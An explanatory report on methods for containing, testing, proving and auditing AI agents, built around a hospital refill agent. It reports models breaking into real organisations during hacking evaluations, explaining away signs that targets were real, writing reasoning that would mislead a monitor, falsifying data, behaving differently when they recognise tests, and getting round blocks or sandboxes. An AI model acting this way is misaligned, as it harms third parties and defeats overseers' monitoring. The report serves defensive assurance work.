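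*AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a rival design, tested CaMeL on a benchmark of office tasks under attack. CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), while three other designs used 2.37 to 3.25 million. CaMeL also scored about half as well as those designs on a combined measure of security and usefulness. *AgentSys* introduced that measure and its own design ranked first on it, so the token counts are the safer comparison.

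CaMeL suits agents with narrow tools better than agents that operate a screen. Foerster and colleagues adapted it for screen-operating agents and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The average plan grew from 52 lines of code to 213, because the privileged model had to prepare for pop-ups and failed clicks that it would never see. The researchers also left out the data policies, which are hard to write for a click because its meaning depends on what is on the screen.

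The interpreter does fairly well as a reference monitor. It handles every tool call, and untrusted text cannot rewrite the plan. But each policy function looks at one call at a time, so it can't easily express a rule such as "every difficult case must eventually reach a clinician". Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before the first call, but this check rejects some safe plans.

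### Proof-carrying agent actions

A hospital may use agents on several platforms, with more control over some than others. It can stop a refill on its own system, but a supplier's scheduling agent might only report what it has already done. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes giving each important action a certificate in a common format. Software first decides whether to allow the action, block it, simulate it or hold it for approval. It then opens a record, notes the assumptions behind the action, waits for a person's approval if necessary and adds the outcome.

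The "proof" is a record that can be replayed by software, which recomputes the decision from the stored evidence and reports any difference. The name comes from proof-carrying code, a 1990s technique in which a program carries a mathematical proof that a computer can check, but Wang's certificates contain no such proof. They also differ from the certificates used for lifts because no third party attests to anything.

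The label on each approval is probably the most useful part for an auditor. It shows whether the approval could stop the action beforehand, was enforced by another system, had no firm gate, or accompanied a report after the event. An ordinary log might record all four as "approved".

Wang tested the system on 96 cases by replaying 24 situations on each of four types of platform. It chose the expected response every time and took well under a millisecond per decision. A set of fixed rules chose the expected response in 58% of cases. The fixed rules caught every severe case, but only 40% of their blocks were correct, so staff would have faced many needless refusals. Wang has not released the test cases or the thresholds, and the same project maintains both the benchmark and the system, so the perfect score is weak evidence about other settings. The platforms supplied only about half of the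 expected records because some of them report only after acting, and the certificate can only disclose that gap.

### Run-time assurance

Aviation engineers have long wanted to use flight software that is too complex to verify. In *run-time assurance*, a monitor watches the complex controller and switches to a simple, verified backup before the aircraft reaches a dangerous state. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. The standards body ASTM International has published a standard practice for using the method in aircraft.

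Let *x* be the aircraft's current state, including its position and speed, and let *R* be a set of safe states in which the backup can always keep the aircraft. When the complex controller proposes a command *u*, the monitor predicts the next state, *f*(*x*, *u*). If that state is in *R*, the monitor permits the command. Otherwise, the backup takes over. An aircraft that starts in *R* therefore stays there, however bad the proposed commands are. Engineers have to verify the sensors, the prediction, the switch and the backup, but not the complex controller.

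The method reduces performance somewhat, because a conservative *R* makes the backup interrupt manoeuvres that would have been safe. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision system applies the same principle to a human pilot. It predicts the aircraft's path, and if a crash is imminent it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its designers made it wait until almost the last moment so that it wouldn't interfere with deliberate low flying.

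The refill agent's backup is to refuse the request and pass the case to a clinician. Refusing is easy to verify but isn't always safe, since a patient who runs out of an epilepsy drug over a weekend could have a seizure. An auditor should therefore check the hand-over as carefully as the refusal, including whether anyone is on duty to receive the case.

### Test environments connected to the internet

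AI companies measure their models' hacking ability by asking them to break into a fictional organisation on a network that is meant to be closed. In 2026 several companies discovered that some of these networks were not.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The prompts described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which supplied the test environments, had known about the connection. The two organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

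In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. Its first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar severity.

Irregular's test environments were also involved in incidents at Meta and Google. According to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access and that the model had then entered another company's systems. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, that Irregular told Google only in late July, and that Google confirmed the incidents after questions from The Wall Street Journal.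 Google said the model stopped once it recognised that the companies were real.

In an OpenAI case that prompted Anthropic's review, models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw, so the barrier existed but was not tamper-proof. The tests run with Irregular, by contrast, had no barrier between the models and the internet.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. In the most serious case, the model's written reasoning would have misled one of Anthropic's newer AI monitors into treating the targets as simulated. A blocked network connection would have worked whatever the model wrote, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four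 incidents.

An auditor who had read only the prompts would have found a clear limit stated every time and might have approved the tests, but the environment did not enforce that limit. To discover this, the auditor would have needed evidence from the running environment, such as its network settings, its connection logs and the result of a harmless attempt to connect from inside. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to instruct models not to use the internet instead of telling them that they have no access.

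The hospital can test the limits on its refill agent in a similar way. In a copy of the live system, staff could submit a draft for an unlisted drug through the containment layer, then try to reach the prescribing system directly from the agent's environment. Both attempts should fail. Staff should repeat them whenever the configuration changes.

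## Testing and proving that the limits hold

The hospital tests its limits by trying twice to get past them. If both attempts fail, staff know that the layer refused one draft for one unlisted drug and that one route to the prescribing system was closed that day, but they still know little about the requests nobody tried.

Moon and Varshney rank evidence by how many situations it covers. *Empirical* evidence covers only the inputs tested. *Distributional* evidence covers a stated population of inputs, such as all the refill requests a hospital receives in a year, and can bound how often the system fails on them. *Universal* evidence is a proof that covers every action the model could request.

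This ranking applies only to evidence about the same property. Doctors can review 500 refills and judge whether each was good for the patient, but a proof about a containment layer cannot establish that. A hospital might therefore have a proof that the system refills only listed drugs, but nothing better than a sample to show that it makes no harmful refills, even though the hospital cares more about preventing harm.

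### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose staff give the refill agent *n* test requests with no containment layer in place, and it never attempts a draft outside its limits. Let *p* be the chance of a violation on any one request. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

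(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By what statisticians call the *rule of three*, if the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a system would pass *n* tests without a failure less than one time in twenty.

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.1%, so the agent could still commit up to about 100 violations in 100,000 refills. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the bound to one violation in 100,000 refills, staff would need 300,000 clean trials.

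One failure raises the 3 in the bound to about 4.7, and two raise it to about 6.3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. The model took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The written limit clearly helped, but two failures in 500 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%.

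Aviation has a much stricter target, which is that a failure that could destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this from operation alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. A fleet of 10,000 would still need 34 years, and the manufacturer would probably have changed the software many times by then. Engineers therefore have to use evidence from the design as well as the flight record.

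### When real use differs from the test

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same population as real requests, that the system stays the same, and that reviewers notice every violation. If staff write 300 requests and reword each one ten times, the 3,000 trials may carry little more information than 300, which would put the bound at 1% instead of 0.1%. If the reviewers miss half of all violations, the bound doubles.

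Changes in use are harder to spot. Suppose the agent makes no errors on ordinary requests but picks the wrong pharmacy for one in fifty patients who have recently moved house. If 30 of the 3,000 test requests came from such patients, the test had a 55% chance of finding no violations. With the same mix of patients, the true rate would be 20 violations in 100,000 refills, well within the bound. Then a large housing estate opens near the hospital, and a third of requests come from people who have just moved. The rate rises to about 670 in 100,000, even though the agent hasn't changed.

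An attacker can cause the same problem on purpose by sending only the kind of request that fails. A bound on the failure rate for ordinary patients does not protect against this.

Testers can get closer to real use by replaying past conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how researchers remove the old model's last reply from recent conversations, have the new model write another, and count the bad replies to predict how often the new model will misbehave after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations, and for one model the researchers registered their predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour in advance. Across all the models, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5 (a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7), but the worst errors were much larger.

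This method can show a hospital whether a new model is likely to be worse than the old one, but it can't find rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

The replayed conversations also come from the past. In OpenAI's data, imperfect simulation caused much of the error, especially the largest errors, and replaying the most recent conversations reduced the error caused by changes in how people used the product. But OpenAI was studying successive versions of a chat product that already had a huge number of users. A hospital that extends its refill agent to a transplant clinic has no past conversations with transplant patients to replay.

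### Tests that the model recognises

Unlike a lift brake, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, because it can sometimes work out that it is in a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled almost all of the traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Replaying real use therefore seemed to solve most of the problem for that model.

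The results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are less reassuring. In 9.6% of 54,218 replayed coding tasks, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated. The rate was 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI points out that several models produced the original traffic, so the last comparison is rough.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt described the harm that inaccurate data would do, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the falsification rate with that prompt is about 0.015%.

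But Apollo also found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting for reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *r* of tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other *n*(1 − *r*) trials are informative, and the bound becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(*n*(1 − *r*))

The bound would double to 0.03% if Astra had recognised half of the 20,000 runs as tests, and would be 1.5% if it had recognised 99% of them. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

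An auditor can't correct for the tests a model recognises just by counting the ones it mentions recognising. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported significant rates of evaluation awareness that the model did not always put into words. The true value of *r* could therefore be much higher than the value estimated from what the model says.

The same difficulty affects apparent improvements. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic said made their behaviour in real settings harder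 to predict. The drop may be mostly real, but nobody can say how much of it would remain outside the test.

Such tests still have some value. When OpenAI left out the replayed tasks where either model had mentioned being evaluated, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Results can also differ between similar tests, even when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Astra never tried to get round a second AI model that had blocked one of its actions, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs. But in a similar test, where the obstacle was an error message or a content restriction, Astra looked for a way round it 19% of the time. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

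Code that compares two patient numbers doesn't have this problem, because it runs the same way in a test as on a ward.

### Proof over every action

The best-known precedent is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the program that controls memory and hardware for all other programs. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code match a mathematical specification of what the kernel should do. The proof covers every input, and a computer checked each step. It took about 20 person-years and assumed that the hardware and compiler worked correctly. seL4 came close to what Anderson had asked for in 1972, a security mechanism small enough to analyse completely.

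Moon and Varshney apply the same idea to agents and call it *containment verification*. They prove that the containment layer obeys a policy whatever the model does. Their only assumption about the model's output is that it reaches the layer as a *typed action*, meaning a request in one of a fixed set of forms. For the refill agent, one form might be "create draft", with a patient number, a drug and a quantity.

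The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. In the code, the AI model is a procedure with no body. The code specifies what type of value the procedure returns but not how it computes one, so the proof has to work for every possible value of that type. Programmers call this a *havoc* assumption. The proof therefore holds even if the model is broken, hostile or under an attacker's control.

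The proof compares two state machines. A state machine starts in some state, receives an action, moves to a new state and produces an event, such as "draft created" or "nothing happened". The *abstract* machine is a short, human-readable description of safe behaviour. The *concrete* machine describes in detail how the containment layer works.

Let *s* be a state of the abstract machine and *t* a state of the concrete one, and write *s* ∼ *t* when the two correspond. Similarly, write *e* ∼ *f* when an abstract event *e* corresponds to a concrete event *f*. The policy is a condition on single steps. *P*(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) means that the abstract machine obeys the policy when action *a* takes it from *s* to *s*′ with event *e*. *Q*(*t*, *a*, *f*, *t*′) means the same for the concrete machine. The proof needs three conditions:

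1. The machines start in corresponding states: *s*₀ ∼ *t*₀.
2. The abstract machine can match every concrete step. If *s* ∼ *t*, and action *a* can take the concrete machine from *t* to *t*′ with event *f*, then the same action can take the abstract machine from *s* to some *s*′ with some event *e*, where *s*′ ∼ *t*′ and *e* ∼ *f*.
3. Safety carries over. For any two steps matched in this way, *P*(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) implies *Q*(*t*, *a*, *f*, *t*′).

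Engineers say that the concrete machine *refines* the abstract one when these conditions hold. The soundness theorem also requires that the abstract machine obey *P* at every step, for every possible sequence of actions. It then follows that, for any sequence *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, … that a model could emit,

*Q*(*t*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *f*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ₊₁) holds for every *i* ≥ 0.

In plain words, no model can make the containment layer produce an event that breaks the policy, whatever it requests and in whatever order.

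The two machines start in corresponding states, and each time the concrete machine moves, the abstract machine has a matching move. All of the abstract machine's moves obey the policy, so by the third condition the concrete machine's move does too. The new states also correspond, so the same argument applies to the next move.

Suppose the refill policy permits a "draft created" event only if the drug is on the approved list and the quantity is 30, 60 or 90 days. A hospital with 200,000 patients and 190 listed drugs has 114 million possible drafts that satisfy this rule and a practically unlimited number that break it. Testers could try only a tiny share of them. The proof instead covers the few lines of code that check each draft against the rule, and it shows that no draft gets past them without satisfying it. The code refuses a request for 91 days, and the theorem treats that refusal as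 a "nothing happened" event.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, an open-source agent framework of about 100 lines. It represents an agent's work as a graph of steps, and the model's output determines which step comes next. Their version allows four types of action. Under the policy, the agent may read files only inside a chosen workspace folder, may call only listed tools, and must stop after a fixed number of steps.

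Writing such a proof by hand is slow, so the researchers built a pipeline in which Claude models wrote the specification and the proof. Dafny then checked the result, and a mistake in the reasoning would have made the check fail. The researchers ran the pipeline four times in total on two workflows, one that reads files and another that searches documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, which is very little effort compared with the 20 person-years spent on seL4, although seL4 is a far bigger program.

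The refill agent also has four actions, so its interface is about the right size, but its rules are more demanding because they depend on prescriptions and visit dates that the layer fetches from hospital records. A proof could show that the layer compares the visit date correctly, but not that a receptionist typed the right date. It is also unclear how well the method would work for larger products. Moon and Varshney say the real engineering test will be frameworks with dozens of action types and more complicated logic.

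### What the proof leaves out

The theorem is about events in a mathematical description of the layer. It applies to a real hospital only under effect exclusivity, which requires that the agent have no route around the layer and that the description include every outside effect. In April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let ordinary programs gain full control of a machine and had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. An agent that exploited such a flaw could bypass the verified layer without altering it.

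*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) presents guarantees, partly checked by computer, for agents that look for security flaws. Like PocketFlow's, these guarantees hold however the model behaves, even under an attacker's influence, but they cover only the effects that pass through the enforcement layer.

Everything else that has to be right belongs to the trusted base. For PocketFlow it includes:

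- the written policy, and the rules for matching abstract states and events to concrete ones
- the code that turns the model's raw output into typed actions
- Dafny's proof checker, and the compiler that translates the verified code into Python
- the arrangements that keep outside effects inside the interface.

The AI model, its training and its prompts are not on the list. Moon and Varshney also ran the compiled program on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only the permitted ones. They needed this ordinary testing because the proof doesn't cover the compiler.

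The description of the layer also leaves out timing and simultaneous requests. Suppose the policy allows one draft per patient per day. Two copies of the layer might check the record at the same moment, each find no draft, and each create one. A proof that covers only one request at a time would not rule this out.

Auditors need to read even a short policy carefully. In the PocketFlow proof, a file counts as "inside the workspace" if its path starts with the workspace's path. If the workspace is /clinic, then /clinic/../payroll meets this condition, but the two dots mean "go up a level", so the path leads to the payroll folder. Other code may resolve the dots before this check, but an auditor would have to find that code and add it to the trusted base.

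A specification can also pass while checking nothing. Moon and Varshney tried to prevent this in two ways. In the normal mode, the AI model that wrote the safety property had no access to the program, so it could not just restate what the program did. The pipeline also checked that each specification was valid Dafny code, and that verification failed both when the pipeline emptied out the proof and when it put a plausible mistake into the proof.

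In the document-search workflow, the sensitive action was reading documents from an approved list, but the standard template for the safety property had only a list of tool calls. When the model that wrote the property could see the program, it left the list of tool calls empty because the template didn't fit. The rule "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no tool calls to check, and the proof did not limit which documents the agent read. Dafny and the three checks still accepted it. In the normal mode, the model treated each document as a tool call, so the rule did limit which documents the agent could read.

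For the refill agent, a rule such as "the agent cancels only prescriptions on the permitted list" would be empty in the same way if the system description never recorded cancellations. An auditor should therefore ask for an example of each rule blocking an action. Moon and Varshney recommend a similar check to confirm that the list behind each rule can contain at least one item.

### Agents that can run any command

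If one of an agent's tools can run any command, the containment layer might correctly detect that the agent used that tool but not what the command did. Coding agents need such a tool for most of their work.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. The software runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and monitors the command's requests to the operating system. It uses these requests to work out what the command did, such as copying or uploading a file. A policy engine written in Lean, another language for computer-checked proofs, then decides whether to keep the changes and release any network traffic, or to discard everything.

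The engine also tracks where sensitive data has gone. In one example, an agent is allowed to upload a status report. It then copies a confidential inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. Tether blocks the second upload because the report now counts as sensitive. The label follows the data through any number of intermediate files.

The researchers tested Tether on two collections of coding tasks, with 344 attacks and 1,590 harmless runs. It blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one collection and 5.0% in the other. Even if all 344 attacks were in scope, by the rule of three Tether could still miss up to about 0.9% of attacks of the same kind, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

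Tether proves properties of its policy engine, such as that a denied action leaves the security state unchanged. It does not prove that the software always correctly determines what a command did, but tests this with large numbers of generated cases. The trusted base includes this software, the operating system's kernel, the tracing software and the network proxy, which is much more than a short list of permitted actions requires.

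Tether also can't follow data in detail through a database or a program already running in the background, though it can block all access to them. A hospital's prescribing system is usually a database, so it is better to give the refill agent four narrow actions than a command line and a sophisticated monitor.

### Proofs for agent skills

Hospitals may also want to add *skills* to an agent. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, for a particular job such as summarising laboratory reports. The scripts could do things that the refill agent's original boundary did not cover. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes a way to prove that a skill uses only the capabilities it declares, such as reading files or connecting to a particular website.

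The proposal has three parts. First, a program analyses the scripts without running them and lists every effect they could have. Second, the software that carries out the agent's requests accepts only those for declared capabilities. Third, a search through all possible sessions up to a certain length looks for any change without an approved entry in the log. The platform repeats these checks when it loads the skill, so it doesn't have to rely on the supplier's results.

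In Metere's example, a skill's description lists fetching web pages from one site and reading files from a cache. The analysis shows that the skill's script also writes to the cache. The write is harmless, but a reviewer who read only the description would have missed it.

The theory is stronger than the accompanying software. Metere's theorem requires an analyser that never misses an effect, but the default code looks for known patterns in the text of the scripts and can miss effects written in other forms. The default search also tries sequences one by one. Ten capabilities and eight actions give about 214 million sequences, which a computer can manage. Metere's example has three capabilities and 100 actions, which give about 10⁶⁰ sequences, so it relies on a more powerful solver that the default software doesn't include.

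The theorem also has a gap. Metere defines containment so that even a refused request for an undeclared capability counts as a violation, but the method does not stop a model from making such a request. The argument works only for actions that the platform carries out.

Metere assumes that the platform is correct, and Moon and Varshney aim to prove much of that, so the two approaches could support each other. Neither would stop an agent from revealing a patient's diagnosis in an ordinary message.

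Once a skill has passed all three checks, Metere's platform no longer requires a person to approve the irreversible actions the skill has declared. This would be a mistake for the refill agent. The clinician has to sign off so that they can catch problems such as a pregnancy mentioned once in another clinic's note, and proving that the agent used only its declared capabilities doesn't make that review unnecessary.

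## What makes a system auditable

Proofs and tests help an auditor predict what the refill agent will do. But if a patient complains in June about a refill she received in March, the auditor needs evidence the system left behind to find out what the agent did. A supplier who calls an agent "auditable" may be promising such evidence, but people use the word in at least four ways.

### Four meanings of "auditable"

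The lisinopril refill is a useful case for comparing them. The agent missed a pregnancy mentioned in another clinic's note and wrote that nothing relevant had changed. A clinician then signed the draft.

An explanation of how a system reached its output gives an auditor only some of the information an audit may need. Some people call a system auditable if someone can provide such an explanation. Researchers who study the inner workings of models often use the term this way, and so do people who want reasons when a bank refuses them a loan. An explanation might let an auditor conclude that the agent gives little weight to notes from other clinics and will probably miss similar facts again. But it wouldn't establish who signed the draft, or whether the agent had opened only this patient's record. Explanations can also be wrong, particularly when the model itself supplies them. Standards bodies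 treat explainability separately from logging. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists a published specification on explainability but shows the main logging standards as still under development.

Engineers and scientists more often use "auditable" to mean that someone else can reproduce a result. Zhao reran the CatchBench scan for surplus permissions with all supporting software fixed at particular versions, and the output matched byte for byte. An auditor could conclude that the code produces the published scores, but not that the scanner would work in a new hospital. The refill would be harder to reproduce. The model may answer differently the second time, the patient's record has probably changed since March, and the supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model. Even a perfect rerun would show only what the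 agent does with those inputs, so the auditor would still need a record showing that the agent received them in March.

Outside auditors often call a system auditable if they can get access to it. Nian and colleagues cite research by Abeba Birhane and others on the barriers that can keep auditors from getting the access and resources they need. An auditor with access can run tests without relying on the supplier's results, and can draw stronger conclusions with deeper access. But an auditor who can question the refill agent freely still can't find out what it did in March if nobody kept a record.

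In the fourth meaning, a system is auditable if an auditor can reconstruct its conduct from records and judge it against rules. Financial auditors take a similar approach, as does the draft European logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). It defines traceability under the EU AI Act as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning from automatic logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Such a reconstruction lets an auditor determine whether a particular refill complied with a particular rule, but it doesn't explain why the model missed the pregnancy, and it is weak evidence about what the agent will do next year.

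A certificate of containment is mainly a claim about actions and limits, so it depends most on the system being auditable in the fourth sense. The other senses still help, since the auditor has to obtain the records and may want to repeat the hospital's tests.

### The verdict an audit should produce

Nian and colleagues give the fullest account of this fourth meaning. Their goal is *accountability*, which means that an auditor can tell whether the system followed the policy and who is responsible for any breach. *Auditability* is the property that makes this possible, and *auditing* is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it and assigning responsibility.

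They argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but it is less obvious in the ordinary sense of "accountable". A court might order a hospital to compensate a patient even if nobody can reconstruct what the hospital's agent did. The hospital would then be accountable for the harm, although it might learn nothing about how to prevent similar harm.

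A defensible audit, in their account, ends in a verdict with five parts:

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

For the lisinopril refill, these might be:

- *s*, the action: the agent created a draft for ninety days of lisinopril for this patient.
- *c*, the context: this was its first attempt, in response to an open refill request.
- *ν*, the finding under a stated policy, which is either "comply" or "violate": comply.
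- *r*, the chain of responsibility: the containment layer created the draft for the agent, which was acting on the patient's request, and a clinician signed it.
- *σ*, the protection on the supporting record: a digital signature on each log entry.

Each part of the verdict requires something different from the system, which gives Nian and colleagues their five dimensions of auditability.

### Five dimensions and how to measure them

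**Action recoverability** concerns what happened. Let *S* be the set of actions in a run that matter to the policy, and let *C* be those for which the record contains at least some information. The *action coverage rate* and *record fidelity* are

ACR = |*C*| / |*S*|

RF = the average, over the actions in *C*, of (needed fields in the record) / (needed fields).

Suppose the refill agent takes 200 such actions in a day and the log contains 190 of them, so ACR is 0.95. An auditor needs five fields to reconstruct each action: patient, drug, dose, quantity and pharmacy. The log leaves out the pharmacy, so RF is 0.8. A log that only records each time the agent used a tool could have an ACR of 1 and an RF close to 0.

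**Lifecycle coverage** is how much of the context around an action the log records. The agent might request 120 days of a drug, receive a refusal, and then request 90. If the log has only the second request, the auditor can't tell whether the agent requested 90 days from the start. *Lifecycle phase coverage* (LPC) is the share of a run's phases, such as refusals, retries and approvals, that the auditor can identify from the record. *Gap burden* (GB) is the total length of the missing phases. Two systems could both have an LPC of 0.9 even though one is missing a single step and the other a thousand. If the log shows no approval, neither measure helps the auditor determine whether the approval never happened or just wasn't recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may help, but they regard the problem as open.

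**Policy checkability** is whether software can decide from the record if an action complied with policy. The *structural policy decidability rate* (SPDR) is the share of rules for which software can do this. *Audit detection latency* is the time from a violation until the record is sufficient to establish it.

**Responsibility attribution** means identifying who was responsible for an action. If one agent passes a job to a second, which uses another company's skill to call an outside service, a log may show only the second agent's call. *Attribution completeness* (AC) is the share of relevant actions for which the auditor can trace the whole chain, from whatever carried out the action back to whoever started it. *Attribution chain depth* is the average length of the chain that the auditor can recover.

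**Evidence integrity** concerns whether anyone could have changed the record. *Integrity strength* (IS) has four levels. At level 0, someone can alter entries without leaving a trace. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography links them. At level 2, each entry includes a hash, or short fingerprint, computed from the entry before it, so a later change breaks the chain. At level 3, digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it. *Verification cost* is the time it takes to verify the record. Signing an old log in June can't show that nobody edited it in April, so the hospital has to protect entries as it writes them.

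Many companies already use dashboards that trace an agent's prompts and tool calls. These help with fixing faults, but they may not record approvals or callers' identities, or protect the records from editing. Only two of the earlier approaches that Nian and colleagues compared provided any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

### How one missing field can defeat an audit

A rule can come out as "comply", "violate" or *undecidable*, for which Nian and colleagues write ⊥. Let *π* be a rule, *F* the set of fields needed to decide it, and *L* the record. Their proposition is that if some field in *F* is missing from the records of every step that could help to decide the rule, then

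*π*(*L*) = ⊥

The proof takes one line. Deciding the rule requires every field in *F*, and combining the records of all the relevant steps doesn't supply the missing one. The researchers say this isn't a deep result, but in practice it means a hospital can't make up for a missing field by logging more events.

The refill agent's log has this problem. Its containment layer stores each request, the decision, the policy version and the result. An auditor can use that record to check whether the drug was on the approved list and the quantity was 30, 60 or 90 days. Three other rules require the dose to match the active prescription, the pharmacy to be the one on file, and the last visit to fall within twelve months. The layer fetches the three values it needs to check these rules from the hospital's records, but doesn't store them. Only two of the five rules are decidable from the log, so SPDR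 is 0.4. Storing the three values would raise it to 1.

The auditor could look up the visit date in the hospital's records today, but a receptionist may have corrected it since March. The log also contains the layer's decision to allow the draft, and Nian and colleagues treat a stored decision as enough to make compliance decidable. That seems too generous, because an auditor who accepts the decision is assuming that the layer worked, which is one of the things the audit is meant to check.

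The wording of the rules also matters. Suppose the hospital combines the limits on quantity and visits into one rule, and the agent drafts a 91-day supply for a patient whose visit date is missing. Read literally, the proposition makes the combined rule undecidable, even though 91 days violates the quantity limit. Writing the limits as separate rules avoids this problem.

### When the record is good enough

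Nian and colleagues call a run auditable, for a given set of rules and a given record, if it meets seven thresholds. ACR, RF, LPC, SPDR, AC and IS must each be at or above their thresholds, and GB must be at or below its threshold. Detection latency, chain depth and verification cost have no thresholds because they describe how slow or laborious an audit would be.

This makes auditability a property of a particular run under particular rules, so a supplier's claim to offer an "auditable agent" means little unless the supplier names the rules and thresholds. Nian and colleagues don't say what the thresholds should be. A hospital could set the ACR threshold at 0.5, and an agent would pass with half its actions missing from the log. Even 0.999 may be too low, because an agent that creates 200,000 drafts a year could leave 200 out of the record, and those might be the ones that broke the rules.

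ACR is also difficult to measure in live use, because calculating it requires the total number of relevant actions, including those never logged. Staff can count the actions they arranged in a test, but on a ward they need another record that the agent doesn't write.

The researchers argue that any sixth dimension would either reduce to one of the five or be a constraint on how to design an audit. For example, they count timeliness under detection latency and treat privacy as a constraint. They don't prove this formally, and access looks like a gap. They say an auditable system must expose its evidence as well as produce and preserve it, but none of the seven thresholds measures whether an auditor can obtain the log. A supplier could keep perfect signed records and refuse to show them. Zhao later closed this gap by requiring that the records for an auditable claim be obtainable.

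For everyday use, Nian and colleagues propose an *Auditability Card* with six questions, one for each dimension and one about missing logs. The hospital might fill it in like this:

| Question on the card | Possible answer for the refill agent |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Every request to the containment layer, with its arguments, the decision and the result. |
| Which phases does the record cover? | Allowed requests, refusals and hand-overs. The prescribing system separately records the clinician's signature. |
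| Which rules can software check from the record? | The approved list and the quantity. Dose, pharmacy and last visit only after the layer starts storing the values it fetches. "No misleading advice" is not checkable. |
| How much of the chain of responsibility is available? | The patient's account, the agent and the clinician who signed. |
| What protects the record from changes? | Signed entries, each linked to the one before. |
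| What happens if logs are missing? | The prescribing system still has the drafts and signatures, but nobody can recover the refused requests. |

The card is useful, even without a pass mark, because a buyer can see before signing a contract that three of the hospital's rules would be impossible to check.

### Evidence that the problem is real and fixable

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of measurements, each from tools that members of their group built.

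To show that current agents fall short, researchers used Agent Audit, a scanner that looks for security flaws in code without running it. In six open-source projects, it reported 617 findings, of which it rated 269 as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without validating it. The researchers argue that a project with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy audit records.

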